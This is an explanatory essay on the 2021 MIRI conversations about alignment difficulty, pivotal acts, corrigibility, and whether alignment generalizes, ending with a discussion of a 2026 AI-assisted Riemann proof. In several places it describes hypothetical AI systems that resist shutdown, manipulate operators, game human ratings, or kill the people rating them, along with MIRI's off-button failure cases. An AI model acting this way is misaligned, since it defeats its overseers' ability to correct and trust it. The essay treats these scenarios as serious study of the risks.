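# The 2021 MIRI Conversations on Alignment Difficulty, Generalization and Learning from Weaker AI Systems

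## What were the 2021 MIRI conversations and what was in dispute?

The 2021 MIRI conversations are a series of chatroom debates about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted them in autumn 2021 and published the logs between November 2021 and February 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, speaks in nearly all of them. Most of the people he argued with also worked on AI risk, but they thought the problem was much more tractable than he did.

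The conversations were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people or better. One such system could both draft a contract and plan a chemistry experiment without having been built for either job. The speakers distinguished an AI's capabilities, which are what it is able to do, from alignment, which is the work of getting it to pursue what its designers intend. A customer-service program that closes complaints quickly by wearing customers down until they give up is capable but badly aligned.

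### Participants and format

*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the page that introduces the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the workplaces of six participants. Besides Yudkowsky, they were Richard Ngo, who had just moved to OpenAI; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC); Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation; and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, moderated and also argued on Yudkowsky's side. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and the researcher Beth Barnes joined at times. Rob Bensinger of MIRI notes in *2021 MIRI Conversations* that he edited and posted the logs and that Matthew Graves helped with the formatting.

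The talks took place in several Discord channels that MIRI had opened. In the first session, on 5 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky talked by text for about three hours, with a break for lunch. Soares mostly stayed out of the discussion. He called the breaks, let onlookers comment during them, and tried to identify the crux of the disagreement. Between sessions, Ngo summarized both positions in a shared document and the others corrected him. For example, Yudkowsky objected to a sentence saying he believed alignment techniques "will not be good enough". He meant that they were far off course as things stood, and a flat prediction of failure sounded to him like giving up.

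MIRI edited the conversations only lightly before publication. Its staff fixed typos, moved some messages so that answers followed questions, and removed the names of people who did not want to appear. In *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), which announced a closing question session, MIRI called the result "almost entirely raw and unedited". A reader in that session, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*, put the length at 198,846 words and asked whether anyone would summarise it. The lack of editing also makes the early logs easy to misread. Yudkowsky remarked afterwards that he can seem to be dodging questions in them, because he had arrived with guesses about where Ngo might be stuck, while Ngo had arrived with questions. Yudkowsky often answers a question only several pages later.

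MIRI divides the series into three parts. The first, from 5 to 20 September, is mostly between Ngo and Yudkowsky and deals with how hard alignment is and what sort of thinking a very powerful AI must do. The second is mostly between Christiano and Yudkowsky and deals with the pace of AI progress. It consists mainly of talks from late September, along with an essay in which Yudkowsky criticized attempts to forecast AGI from the computing power of brains, and a reply from Karnofsky in December. In the third part, Ngo sets out his own view and finishes his exchange with Yudkowsky, and Christiano and Yudkowsky return to predictions in a thread that ran until 27 November. Shah and Yudkowsky close the series with a discussion, held from 6 to 14 November, of why alignment might fail.

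MIRI (2021) posted the first Christiano debate on 22 November 2021, more than two months after it took place. According to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), the last logs went up on 28 February 2022. The question session followed on 2 March. At the end of 2022, the AI company Conjecture began hosting similar debates, and *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* credits the idea to the success of the MIRI series.

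In November 2021 Shah drafted a newsletter summary of Yudkowsky's discussion with Ngo that began with Yudkowsky's "main argument", and sent it round for checking. In the emails printed in MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Yudkowsky asked people not to use that phrase for anything he had not described that way himself. He had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions, and would have emphasized different things if the questions had been different. In a note at the head of the first log, he asked writers to use "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is". Shah accepted the wording, but he still wanted to know whether refuting the argument would change Yudkowsky's mind or whether it was one of many independent reasons for pessimism, and he thought his readers would want to know too. The question is fair, because an objection that defeats one of ten independent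 arguments achieves much less than one that defeats the only argument. Ngo also found that Shah's text, though careful, attributed to him a view he did not hold, that people would carry out an AI's plans only when those plans would save the world.

### AI in late 2021

Nearly every system the speakers mention is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast quantity of adjustable numbers. These numbers are set by a procedure called gradient descent. The network produces an output, a formula measures how wrong it was, and calculus determines which way to adjust each number to reduce the error slightly. After many repetitions over enormous amounts of data, the network becomes good at the task, although no programmer wrote down how to do it. In 2021, nobody could work out more than fragments of how a network reached its answers by looking at the finished numbers.

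The participants often refer to three AI systems. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and in the process picked up some ability to translate, answer questions and imitate reasoning. Codex, a related model, learned from program code and could write short programs from English descriptions. DeepMind's MuZero mastered Go, chess and Atari games without being told the rules, and it searched ahead through possible continuations before each move.

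Some goals, such as politeness, are hard to put into a formula. For these, researchers had begun to train networks on human ratings. People compare several outputs, and training pushes the network towards the kind they prefer. But a rating is only a stand-in for what people want. On 5 September Ngo described the best-known way for this to go wrong, in which the AI learns to do whatever earns a high rating, even if the person giving it would object if they fully understood the situation.

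Ngo and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from GPT-3. Ngo saw some evidence in it that an AI could reason fairly well while having little in the way of goals of its own. Yudkowsky saw it as a collection of memorised shallow patterns. He doubted that adding more layers would be enough to produce AGI, and expected the first AGI to resemble MuZero at least in having a setting that could be turned up. MuZero searches deeper when it gets more computing time, and GPT-3 had no equivalent. But he admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him. In a debate years before, the economist Robin Hanson had expected an AI to need separate training for each subject, while Yudkowsky had argued that a complex design could generalize across many. GPT-3 generalized more widely than Yudkowsky had argued for, with a simpler design.

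### The discussion on AGI interventions

MIRI had opened the Discord channels to work through its disagreements about AGI with Ngo, Open Philanthropy and others. In a separate chat in early September 2021, invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous, questioned Yudkowsky about what could still be done. MIRI (2021) published an edited transcript of this chat on 11 November, shortly before the first of the debates. When asked how he would redirect the field's research, Yudkowsky said that he did not know and that the position looked "incredibly grim".

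He attributed this more to technical difficulty than to politics. He argued that if a few careful groups built AGI first, others would build or steal it within about three months to two years, and eventually one of them would run it at a strength that would kill everyone. The careful groups would need an AI strong enough to prevent that, and nobody knew how to align one in the time available. Success would require what he called a miracle, meaning some way in which the situation turned out better than his model predicted. Because he could not say which miracle to expect, he recommended preparations that would help with many of them, such as the capacity to run large unpublished experiments, more freedom for researchers to keep results to themselves, and a search for exceptional people with new ideas. He was scathing about existing work. He said Christiano was one of the few people trying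 to have foundational ideas at all, and that the ideas were "all wrong".

The guests pushed back. One thought it very unlikely that a system which seemed to follow human values would suddenly change its behavior at some higher level of power, and expected signs beforehand. Another proposed using AI only for well-specified tasks in which people can follow the reasons for each step, to gain time for study. Yudkowsky replied that an AI weak enough for people to check in this way is too weak to save the world. Steve Omohundro, the only guest who gave his name, wanted to let AI systems act only within limits that a mathematical proof had shown to be safe. Yudkowsky asked him what such a theorem would even state, given that the systems were enormous arrays of numbers that nobody could interpret.

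Much of the series covers the same material at greater length and names the participants. One participant, apparently Christiano, wrote in the closing question session that he joined because he felt Yudkowsky was "overselling" his way of thinking about the future.

### Pivotal acts, consequentialism and corrigibility

Yudkowsky demanded an AI strong enough to save the world, which in the logs means one that can carry out a "pivotal act". This is something done with the first AGI that stops anyone else from building one that destroys the world. His stock example, which he gave Ngo on 5 September, is an AI that builds self-replicating microscopic machines and uses them to melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI runs. He was not proposing to do this. He used the example to show roughly how much power he thought necessary without naming the act he actually had in mind, which he thought just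 as far outside acceptable politics. Ngo suggested a milder act, using an AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can, and they first argued about whether that would be any safer.

Yudkowsky held that any pivotal act he could imagine working needs an AI that does consequentialism. In these conversations, the word means searching through possible actions for those that lead to a chosen outcome, not the ethical theory. People do a rough version of this. A person can find food in very different places by different means, so something in her must be choosing actions based on what they lead to. The same flexibility makes an AI useful and, if it pursues the wrong outcome, very hard to stop.

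Corrigibility would keep such an AI stoppable, because a corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown even when its makers did not build it exactly right. For example, a robot fetching coffee should let its owner switch it off, even though it then can't bring the coffee. Soares used an analogy to explain why he thought corrigibility was so awkward to combine with consequentialism. He compared a plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. A good plan has to refocus the beam when there is fog in the way and redirect it when there are mirrors. People who shut the AI down are like more fog, and people who change its aims are like more mirrors, so the designers are asking for a plan that corrects for every disturbance except their own interventions.

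### The three disputed questions

The first dispute is over whether alignment learned in weak systems carries over to strong ones. A system generalizes when behaviour it learned in training carries over to situations it did not see there. Yudkowsky gave the example of a system that has learned to drive red cars and will have little trouble with a blue one. He expected abilities to generalize in this way, but good behaviour to do so much less reliably once an AI was far out of distribution, meaning in circumstances unlike its training. He also held that alignment must work the first time it matters, because nobody would survive to correct a failure. Soares leaned the same way. Ngo, Christiano and Shah were more hopeful about prosaic alignment, Christiano's term for aligning AI built by methods much like today's. One example is training a successor of GPT-3 on human ratings until it follows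 instructions.

The gap between participants could be narrow. Shah, for example, said he was in "violent agreement" that plans with very large effects require consequentialist reasoning, that such reasoning is frightening, and that people will end up building systems that do it. He was more optimistic because he thought imperfect safeguards might keep working until an AI was intelligent enough to perform a pivotal act, an AI might turn out to have good enough aims without much special effort, and there would be some coordination against the riskiest uses.

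The second dispute is whether progress during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, will be gradual enough to give people usable feedback. Christiano leaned towards a slow or soft takeoff. In a 2018 essay, he had said that takeoff would count as slow if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Shah also expected smooth improvement. Yudkowsky leaned towards a fast or hard takeoff, in which the economy grows at about its usual rate until an AI abruptly ends the world. "Slow" is misleading, since an economy that doubles in four years grows at about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

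The third question is whether the parties could turn their dispute into predictions or bets that would resolve soon enough to be useful. Ngo and Christiano leaned towards yes. Ngo wanted advance predictions to tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors", and could not yet say which of the two Yudkowsky's consequentialism was. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity earned trust when astronomers used it to find Neptune, but nobody expects to find a planet using probability theory, and he thought his own idea was more like probability theory. Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually agreed on one bet, about when an AI would solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

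## Can an AI be useful enough to matter without being dangerous?

Ngo began the first session, on 5 September 2021, by agreeing that people would find it very hard to align an AI of unlimited ability. He was still fairly hopeful, because he expected AIs to be doing most of the alignment work before anyone had to align such an AI. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could be good enough at alignment work and still be safe to use. They argued about this for most of that session and the next, on 8 September.

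### The pivotal-act argument

The log of these sessions by Ngo and Yudkowsky opens with Yudkowsky's forecast that the first few groups to get AGI would have between three months and two years before someone else's AGI destroyed the world. He gave the same forecast in the chat on AGI interventions. The pivotal act has to happen within that time. This was his best case, because it assumes that the first groups all have the sense not to turn their systems up too far. The AGI has to contribute something beyond human ability, because otherwise people could perform the act today, and Yudkowsky knew of no pivotal act that people could perform without AGI.

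Yudkowsky did not think his placeholder, "melt all GPUs", was a good choice of act. The microscopic machines would have to work in the open air, where complications would force their designers to get a great many details right. He thought the act he actually had in mind would be easier to align. In a later session, he and Ngo discussed a test that leaves politics out. The AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level. Yudkowsky thought this would require inventing a new branch of engineering in a domain where detailed simulations take too much compute to run many of them. He expected that the first AI able to do it would also be able to end the world.

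Yudkowsky thought that Ngo's milder act, having an AI do alignment research, was more dangerous than having it design nanomachines. An AI can design nanomachines by thinking about physics and chemistry, but to solve alignment it would probably have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. An AI would need the same knowledge to improve itself or manipulate its makers. He guessed that any workable method would consist almost entirely of keeping the AI's thoughts away from those subjects. Ngo suggested that solving an intellectual problem is safer than achieving something in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call the task.

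### Deep and shallow patterns

Yudkowsky feared strong AIs because of how he believed they would have to think. He used "shallow pattern" to mean a memorised regularity that works close to the examples it came from. A deep pattern is a general way of finding actions that lead to a result, and it works even in unfamiliar subjects. Evolution shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes and scheming against each other, but people later used those brains to prove theorems and build nuclear power plants, which had never helped their ancestors have more children. Yudkowsky concluded that getting very good at one hard thing can bring many other abilities with it.

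Yudkowsky's example of red and blue cars makes the same point, since driving one is almost the same task as driving the other. Training a system only on red cars won't keep it from learning to drive blue ones, though its designers may be able to make it refuse. Ngo wanted an AI that could do brilliant science but couldn't take over the world, and Yudkowsky compared this to asking for a system that could drive only red cars. He added that such an AI was possible in principle, but his claim was about the first system that training is likely to find.

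The discussion was difficult partly because Yudkowsky saw search where Ngo saw none. Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex recognises objects without seeming to search. Yudkowsky replied that no animal consists of only a visual cortex. A cat as a whole finds movements that end with a caught mouse, and it keeps finding them when the room or the mouse changes. When it fails, many parts of its brain change a little, so no single part has to contain the search.

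Ngo also asked whether a mind could run on rules instead of goals. Yudkowsky compared this to a bureaucracy. He argued that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. To work as well as a person with a goal, a book of regulations would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". Tallinn later commented that people put up with this inefficiency for good reason, since a rule-follower is easier to predict and so easier to trust.

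In a document of 25 September, Ngo argued for a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, rather than two distinct kinds of pattern. He reasoned that a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must begin to describe them abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds up a model of the world. He admitted that this view deserved less credit because he had adopted it only after seeing OpenAI's GPT models. Yudkowsky agreed that memorising more patterns forces a system to abstract, but he thought that designs like GPT-3's might, like earlier designs, reach the limit of their depth well before they matched people.

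Ngo still held this view the following spring. In *13*, an episode of his AI safety podcast, Filan (2022) raised the common intuition that pattern recognition is different from real reasoning. Ngo answered that AGI would certainly need reasoning, but that the two were closely related. He said that scientists think in metaphors, and that explicit reasoning may be a kind of pattern matching in which the mind recognises patterns that have the right sort of justification.

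In the first session they agreed that a system with only shallow patterns should fail on examples slightly outside its training data, which gives a rough test for shallowness. Yudkowsky started to say that a successor to GPT-3 might manage 27 times 18 but not the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, then conceded that, judging by Codex, the two problems were very close together. The test is useful, but "slightly outside" has no fixed meaning, so someone who expects only deep systems to be dangerous can keep calling a system shallow until it does harm.

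### Ngo's case for capable AIs with weak goals

Ngo thought people were a poor guide to how ability and ambition go together. Human ancestors evolved in a harsh world where they had to keep themselves alive and compete with one another. Genes also carry very little knowledge from parents to children, so each child has to learn about the world afresh, which favours minds that can cope with new tasks. Ngo called this the genomic bottleneck and counted it as one reason why people are so "agentic", by which he roughly meant that they have large-scale motivations and can pursue them over long periods. An AI that learns mathematics or science faces none of these pressures, and human brains have been selected very little for doing science. So Ngo expected AIs to overtake people at understanding the world well before they matched them at seeking power, and to do alignment research in the interval.

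Yudkowsky accepted most of what Ngo said about evolution, but replied that eliminating five reasons for disaster doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. He thought that an AI at the level of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he worried more about one at Einstein's level. The best human scientists had not been narrow specialists. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, also thought about politics and what it means to have consistent preferences.

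Each of them also thought the other was prone to a bias. Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what two skills have in common will overestimate how easily the skills can be separated. Ngo replied that people who don't know how the skills work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens too, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear. Because they didn't know how the skills work, neither of them could show which bias was larger.

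In his September document, Ngo attributed people's vast advantage over chimpanzees in technology to bigger brains, small changes that make human infants attend to language and copy others, and a rich culture to learn from. He doubted that human brains had acquired some new and more general way of thinking, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and evolution had little time to produce a new design. On this account, a chimpanzee has fairly general intelligence that evolution never directed at science. Similarly, getting an AI that learned only to answer questions to act effectively in the world would be about as hard as teaching a chimpanzee to do science.

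Beth Barnes was not convinced by Ngo's analogy, because she thought that predicting the world and influencing it probably have far more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. That seems right to me only if the questions an AI answers include questions about what to do, as the useful ones mostly would. Shulman argued separately that a mind that makes fewer errors at each step can carry out much longer chains of reasoning, so a modest improvement might bring very large gains in engineering, strategy or persuasion.

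Ngo expected three kinds of training to contribute to AGI. In self-supervised training, a network learns to predict text, code or video. In task-based reinforcement learning, people reward it for doing well on tasks of limited scope, perhaps using other AIs to help them judge the work. In open-ended reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for reaching long-term goals in a rich environment. Most of Ngo's probability of catastrophe came from open-ended training, which he thought was a long way off because real-world feedback on long-term goals arrives slowly and rich artificial environments are hard to build. His hopes rested on task-based training, which he expected to produce AIs that would change the situation before then.

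Yudkowsky saw some merit in limiting the tasks but none in the human feedback. He also expected environments to be a minor obstacle, since posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. In the first session Ngo had described an AI that can run experiments for hours or days but can't keep track of them over a month, because it was never trained to remember for that long. Yudkowsky said that limits of this sort were among his own tactics for reducing the danger, though he did not think they would make the AI safe. Its attention span might turn out longer than its training required, as happened with Transformer-XL, a language model that trained on passages of what he recalled as about 380 tokens, or word fragments, and then handled about 4,000. He also kept asking what the weakened AI was for, pointing out that a rock would be perfectly safe but not enough to save the world.

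### AIs that only write plans

On 8 September Ngo proposed an AI that makes better plans than any person but only writes them down, leaving people to decide what to do. Yudkowsky asked why this would be safer. If a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, he argued, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person reads it and types it into an email.

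Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky was worried that people would reward plans they approved of, so the AI would learn to write plans that win approval. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen, but he said the problem would remain even if the designers got exactly what they asked for. He imagined a time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. It has no mind and wants nothing, but if killing its operators leads to more paperclips, it will output actions that kill them. In his view, the danger comes from selecting strongly for an outcome, and a written plan that works is the product of such a selection.

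Ngo then refined the proposal so that the AI would plan only for hypothetical situations. It would reason about how to reach a goal, but it would not choose its words to reach a goal of its own. Yudkowsky said this design was coherent and might be somewhat safer, but that training on hypothetical problems would not reliably produce it. He added that it would be one line of code away from the dangerous version, because anyone could enter the real world as the hypothetical situation.

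An AI that answers truthfully about a hypothetical case has no reason to deceive the person reading the answer, while an AI with its own aims might. Building on this difference, Ngo suggested that training could perhaps produce an AI that spends 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating whoever will carry out the plan. He also suggested that short plans with only the broad details would leave less room for manipulation. Yudkowsky answered that 1 per cent of its thought is enough for an AI designing nanomachines to work out how to kill the operators. He said he could write a short program that safely prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but a short plan is valuable only if it was hard to find, and an AI that can find it must understand a great deal about the world.

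### Why a plan that overcomes obstacles resists correction

Soares thought that part of Yudkowsky's point had not got across, and on 12 September he wrote a long explanation of it. He asked Ngo to set aside the AI and consider the plan, because some plans are frightening wherever they come from. His example was a plan for founding a company that makes its owner rich almost every time, whoever the competitors are and whatever goes wrong. To be that reliable, the plan must include ways to notice problems and recover from them, and it might include very good methods for finding a competitor's psychological weak points.

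He then asked what makes such a plan work. If someone had pressed GPT-3 for a detailed plan to save the world, the steps would have worked against each other. One part might trade five oranges for two apples, and a later part might trade the two apples back for four oranges, leaving the planner with one orange fewer. In a good plan the steps reinforce one another, like the light waves that keep a laser's beam narrow. Mathematical results about consistent choice partly support this comparison. They show that an agent whose trades never lose it anything for nothing behaves as if it had fixed preferences, but they do not show what those preferences are. This worried Soares, because a plan can pursue the wrong goal very effectively.

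This reasoning explains the fog and mirrors in Soares's comparison. Whatever keeps a plan on course also works against people who try to shut the AI down or change its goal. Soares called a plan that makes an exception for them a very unnatural kind of object. Yudkowsky liked the comparison and added that a roomful of people at a MIRI workshop had once spent several days trying to describe a system that would let its operators shut it down without steering them towards or away from doing so, but every proposal failed.

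The laser comparison explains why making an AI competent does not automatically make it correctable. It does not show that correction is impossible, and Soares accepted that someone with enough understanding could build a mind whose plans fail in one chosen respect. The comparison also does not establish how laser-like a plan must be to be useful. Soares suspected that Ngo accepted the whole argument but thought the world could be saved without laser-like plans.

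### Getting by with less power

In the next session, Soares framed the disagreement as being about how long AIs might be strong enough to help a great deal but still too weak to be frightening. If that period were long, people could learn practical alignment on those AIs, and perhaps use them to end the danger. Yudkowsky did not expect such a period to last, but he said he would have no right to complain at reality if it did. Its length depends on the pace of AI progress, which he later debated with Christiano.

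In late 2022, Soares and Holden Karnofsky discussed the alignment research that Ngo wanted AIs to do, and Karnofsky described the result in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. They imagined a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 that learns to predict text and then gets around ten rounds of further training to imitate a particular alignment researcher. Karnofsky chose this setup because it seemed unusually safe, since a faithful copy of a decent researcher would also be decent.

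Soares thought it would probably go wrong anyway. He argued that in research at the edge of current knowledge, the model can no longer predict the researcher's next step by recalling similar cases. It has to learn the habits behind the steps, such as removing obstacles, gaining options and asking what the work is ultimately for. These habits serve almost any goal, including a bad one. Without them the model would lose direction, perhaps analysing a part of a network that it had already finished. Soares also thought it would learn the researcher's restraint much more slowly than these habits. He was about 85 per cent confident that attempts to train an AI for research of this quality would be dangerous by default. Karnofsky thought this possible but much less likely. Neither had experimental evidence. Soares's case depends on whether a model learns the habits before the restraint, which experiments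 could in principle measure.

The AI could also do less if governments did more. Ngo suggested on 8 September that AIs might monitor AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together without fear of a secret race, or might produce evidence of the danger that convinced world leaders. Yudkowsky thought the monitoring was politically unrealistic, and he regarded superhuman persuasion as about the worst ability to try to align.

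Ngo later compared the effort such measures would take with past efforts. He guessed that the United States and China could keep every other country from leading in AI with about as much effort as the bans on chemical and biological weapons had taken, and that a joint American and Chinese AGI project would take about as much as the Apollo Moon programme. Yudkowsky said the first guess was wholly wrong and that the effort would be closer to that of the First World War. He argued that countries gave up chemical weapons because people hated them and few were making much money from them, and that neither is true of AI. Shulman agreed that a ban on AI would be much harder, but pointed out that the most advanced chips all depend on a single supply chain, which runs through ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Yudkowsky came to agree with him somewhat. They both thought that if that supply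 chain vanished, the world would probably not rebuild it within two years but probably would within ten.

That estimate matters for the pivotal-act argument because Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years makes so much power necessary. If governments could control the chips for several years, a weaker AI might have time to be useful. But governments would have to be willing, and Ngo ended the document less hopeful about them. He decided that his proposals needed too much effort to justify his initial optimism. Although he found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected, on balance he thought the risk from AI was higher than he had believed before the debate.

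### Theorem-proving as a test case

Ngo and Yudkowsky's clearest example of an ability that might be safe was mathematics. On 5 September Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He imagined one system that sets problems and another that learns to solve them. He expected the solver to become far better than any person at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the world.

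Yudkowsky did not rule out such an AI. He thought Ngo was underestimating how much proving theorems has in common with other thinking, since mathematicians set themselves smaller goals on the way to larger ones. But he thought a designer might be able to keep the parts of a theorem prover separate. A network could supply a huge stock of shallow patterns about proofs, and a simple outer program, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero, could direct the search. Such a system might prove theorems beyond human reach and never think about itself. If aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a computer-checkable proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, he said there would be a plausible route to saving the world.

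Yudkowsky knew of no pivotal act that consists of proofs. Ngo hoped to get from mathematics to science, and from there to alignment. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science is more dangerous than mathematics. People have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a proof. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it must model that world. And it often has to design experiments, which means searching for actions with particular consequences. Ngo replied that these are matters of degree, and that some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics. Yudkowsky granted that an AI that only studied data collected by others would be safer than one that ran experiments, but he knew of no pivotal act it could perform either.

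Later that month, Ngo predicted that AIs would be superhuman at theorem-proving and much else while still far from AGI, and he supposed that Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with one designing nanomachines.

### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it as millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) described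 it as unreadable to humans. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Harrison Dupré also noted that OpenAI had announced two months earlier that one of its models had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow. That announcement was followed by a dispute over credit.

Ngo can point out that AIs have gone well beyond the best human mathematicians without taking over the world. This fits his expectation that great intellectual ability would arrive before great power. But it doesn't confirm his picture of a prover without real-world goals, because Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and carries out tasks on computers, and a correct proof reveals very little about its author's goals. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge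 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This fits Ngo's 2021 suggestion that people might get a lot out of less general AIs by filling in the gaps.

Yudkowsky can say that he allowed for this theorem five years in advance, so the proof does not refute him. He can add that the proof came from a general model, much as his comparison with the cars would suggest, although Anthropic had also trained Claude for many other kinds of work. He can't count the proof as evidence that such a model is close to being able to take over. He had thought that a shallow prover might be safe. If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with shallow patterns, then shallow patterns can do much more than the word suggests, as Ngo had argued. If it used deep ones, then an AI can have deep patterns, at least in mathematics,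 without immediate disaster. Yudkowsky could accept either conclusion, since he never said that every deep system would be strong enough to kill everyone, but either would make the distinction between shallow and deep patterns less useful as a warning sign.

The proof is least informative about Ngo's plan to have AIs do the alignment research. Mathematicians could accept 250,000 unread pages because a computer could check them against a precise statement written in 1859. Alignment has no such statement to check a proof against. When Omohundro proposed in 2021 to keep AIs within limits proven safe, Yudkowsky asked him what the theorem would be. We can't answer that question just by building a better prover.

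## Why might an AI's abilities carry over to new situations when its alignment does not?

If nobody can state alignment precisely enough to prove it, developers have to train it. They reward an AI for behaving well and hope that it also behaves well in situations it wasn't trained on. On 6 November 2021, Shah asked Yudkowsky why he was so sure that this would fail. Shah found stories of disaster as vague as Yudkowsky found stories of success. He could picture a misaligned superintelligence designing a pathogen that kills everyone, but not how people would come to build it or why its aims would be so bad. In the log of their conversation, Yudkowsky asked Shah to suppose that someone scaled up a system much like MuZero. They returned to this example a week later.

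### The scaled-up MuZero

In the example, rather naive developers train the system on nearly everything they have. The system plays all the video games, predicts text and images, solves randomly generated puzzles, and uses robots and webcams to do physical tasks whose success is easy to label. The games make it better at planning, and the variety of tasks makes it connect what it has learned from each. It also learns about people, whom Yudkowsky called "the Things That Generate Text", from hundreds of terabytes of web pages.

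At some point the system works out that some of its problems involve those people, and it starts making plans to influence them. Yudkowsky did not consider this a new kind of problem. A player of Super Mario Bros has to understand and plan around Goombas, small creatures that walk into Mario's path. People are far more complicated than Goombas and have plans of their own, but the system would already have met opponents like that in the strategy game StarCraft. Shah thought an AI might take longer to start making such plans than Yudkowsky expected, but agreed that it eventually would.

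Shah then added a second stage of training, in which the developers show the system a tweet, an email or a message that a user might have seen, and ask it to reply. The user says which replies are good, and training pushes the system towards those. Yudkowsky called a setting like this a "weak-safe" domain. The AI is not smart enough to do serious damage in it or to fool people, so people can judge its replies. The messages are varied, but none asks the AI to build nanomachines.

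Yudkowsky thought the developers could not also train the system by rating its designs for nanomachines. He expected the first design from a superintelligent, misaligned system to kill the people who were supposed to rate it. Even if they survived, they would be unable to tell a good design from a bad one. Training by reward also works by reinforcing good attempts, and there might be none.

### The argument step by step

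Yudkowsky did not set out his case as a list, but what he told Shah amounts to the following:

1. People can train an AI to behave well only where it is too weak to do serious harm and they can judge what it does.
2. An AI strong enough for a pivotal act will face situations very unlike those, and its own thinking will have changed too.
3. Its ability to find actions that reach a goal will still work in the new situations.
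4. Its willingness to accept correction will not, and neither will its tendency to aim at what people want.
5. It will therefore pursue some other goal effectively, and resist people who try to stop it.

He compressed the middle of this into one sentence, saying that he expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail".

Yudkowsky said that the dangerous situations differ from the safe ones in ways that never varied across the training examples. An AI that has only ever answered emails, for example, has never had a chance to disable the people rating it. In its training, "do what the user wants" and "do whatever gets a good rating" nearly always lead to the same reply, so we can't tell from the ratings which of the two it has learned. Similarly, whatever part of the network makes the AI cooperative learned to influence the thoughts of a weaker mind, and a stronger mind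 will have kinds of thoughts that this part was never trained on.

Being in a situation unlike its training is not enough to make an AI's good behaviour fail, as Yudkowsky himself said. Human intelligence evolved on the savannah and still works in space. Shah used the example of the coloured cars to challenge him. He argued that Yudkowsky would never accept that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones, and asked why an AI that learned good behaviour only in situations where it was too weak to be dangerous must behave badly elsewhere. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs a reason why abilities carry over better than good behaviour does.

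### Corrigibility and the off button

Yudkowsky's first reason was that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with the structure of anything good at reaching goals. Soares's laser comparison had given Ngo the intuition for this claim. The evidence for it came from MIRI's attempts to describe an AI that lets people switch it off.

A toy example shows how these attempts go wrong. Suppose an AI scores 10 points for making coffee and nothing if someone presses its off button first, which gives it a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If its designers award 12 points for being off, it will press the button itself or provoke someone else into pressing it. If they instead adjust the score so that being off always earns exactly as much as carrying on, the AI won't resist being turned off, but it also won't try to keep the button working. And it will take absurd bets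 that nobody will press the button, because the adjustment makes up for its losses whenever somebody does.

Soares gave Shah a list of such failures on 7 November. One design tries to persuade people to shut it down whenever it is doing badly. Another makes those unreasonable bets. A third destroys an operator's brain to copy it, over the operator's protests, then consults the copy instead of listening to the operator's colleagues. MIRI's 2015 paper *Corrigibility* covers one idea, which came from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Soares recalled that people had raised and rejected many others in those years. MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict between corrigibility and effective goal pursuit was only superficial, but Soares wrote that it had failed.

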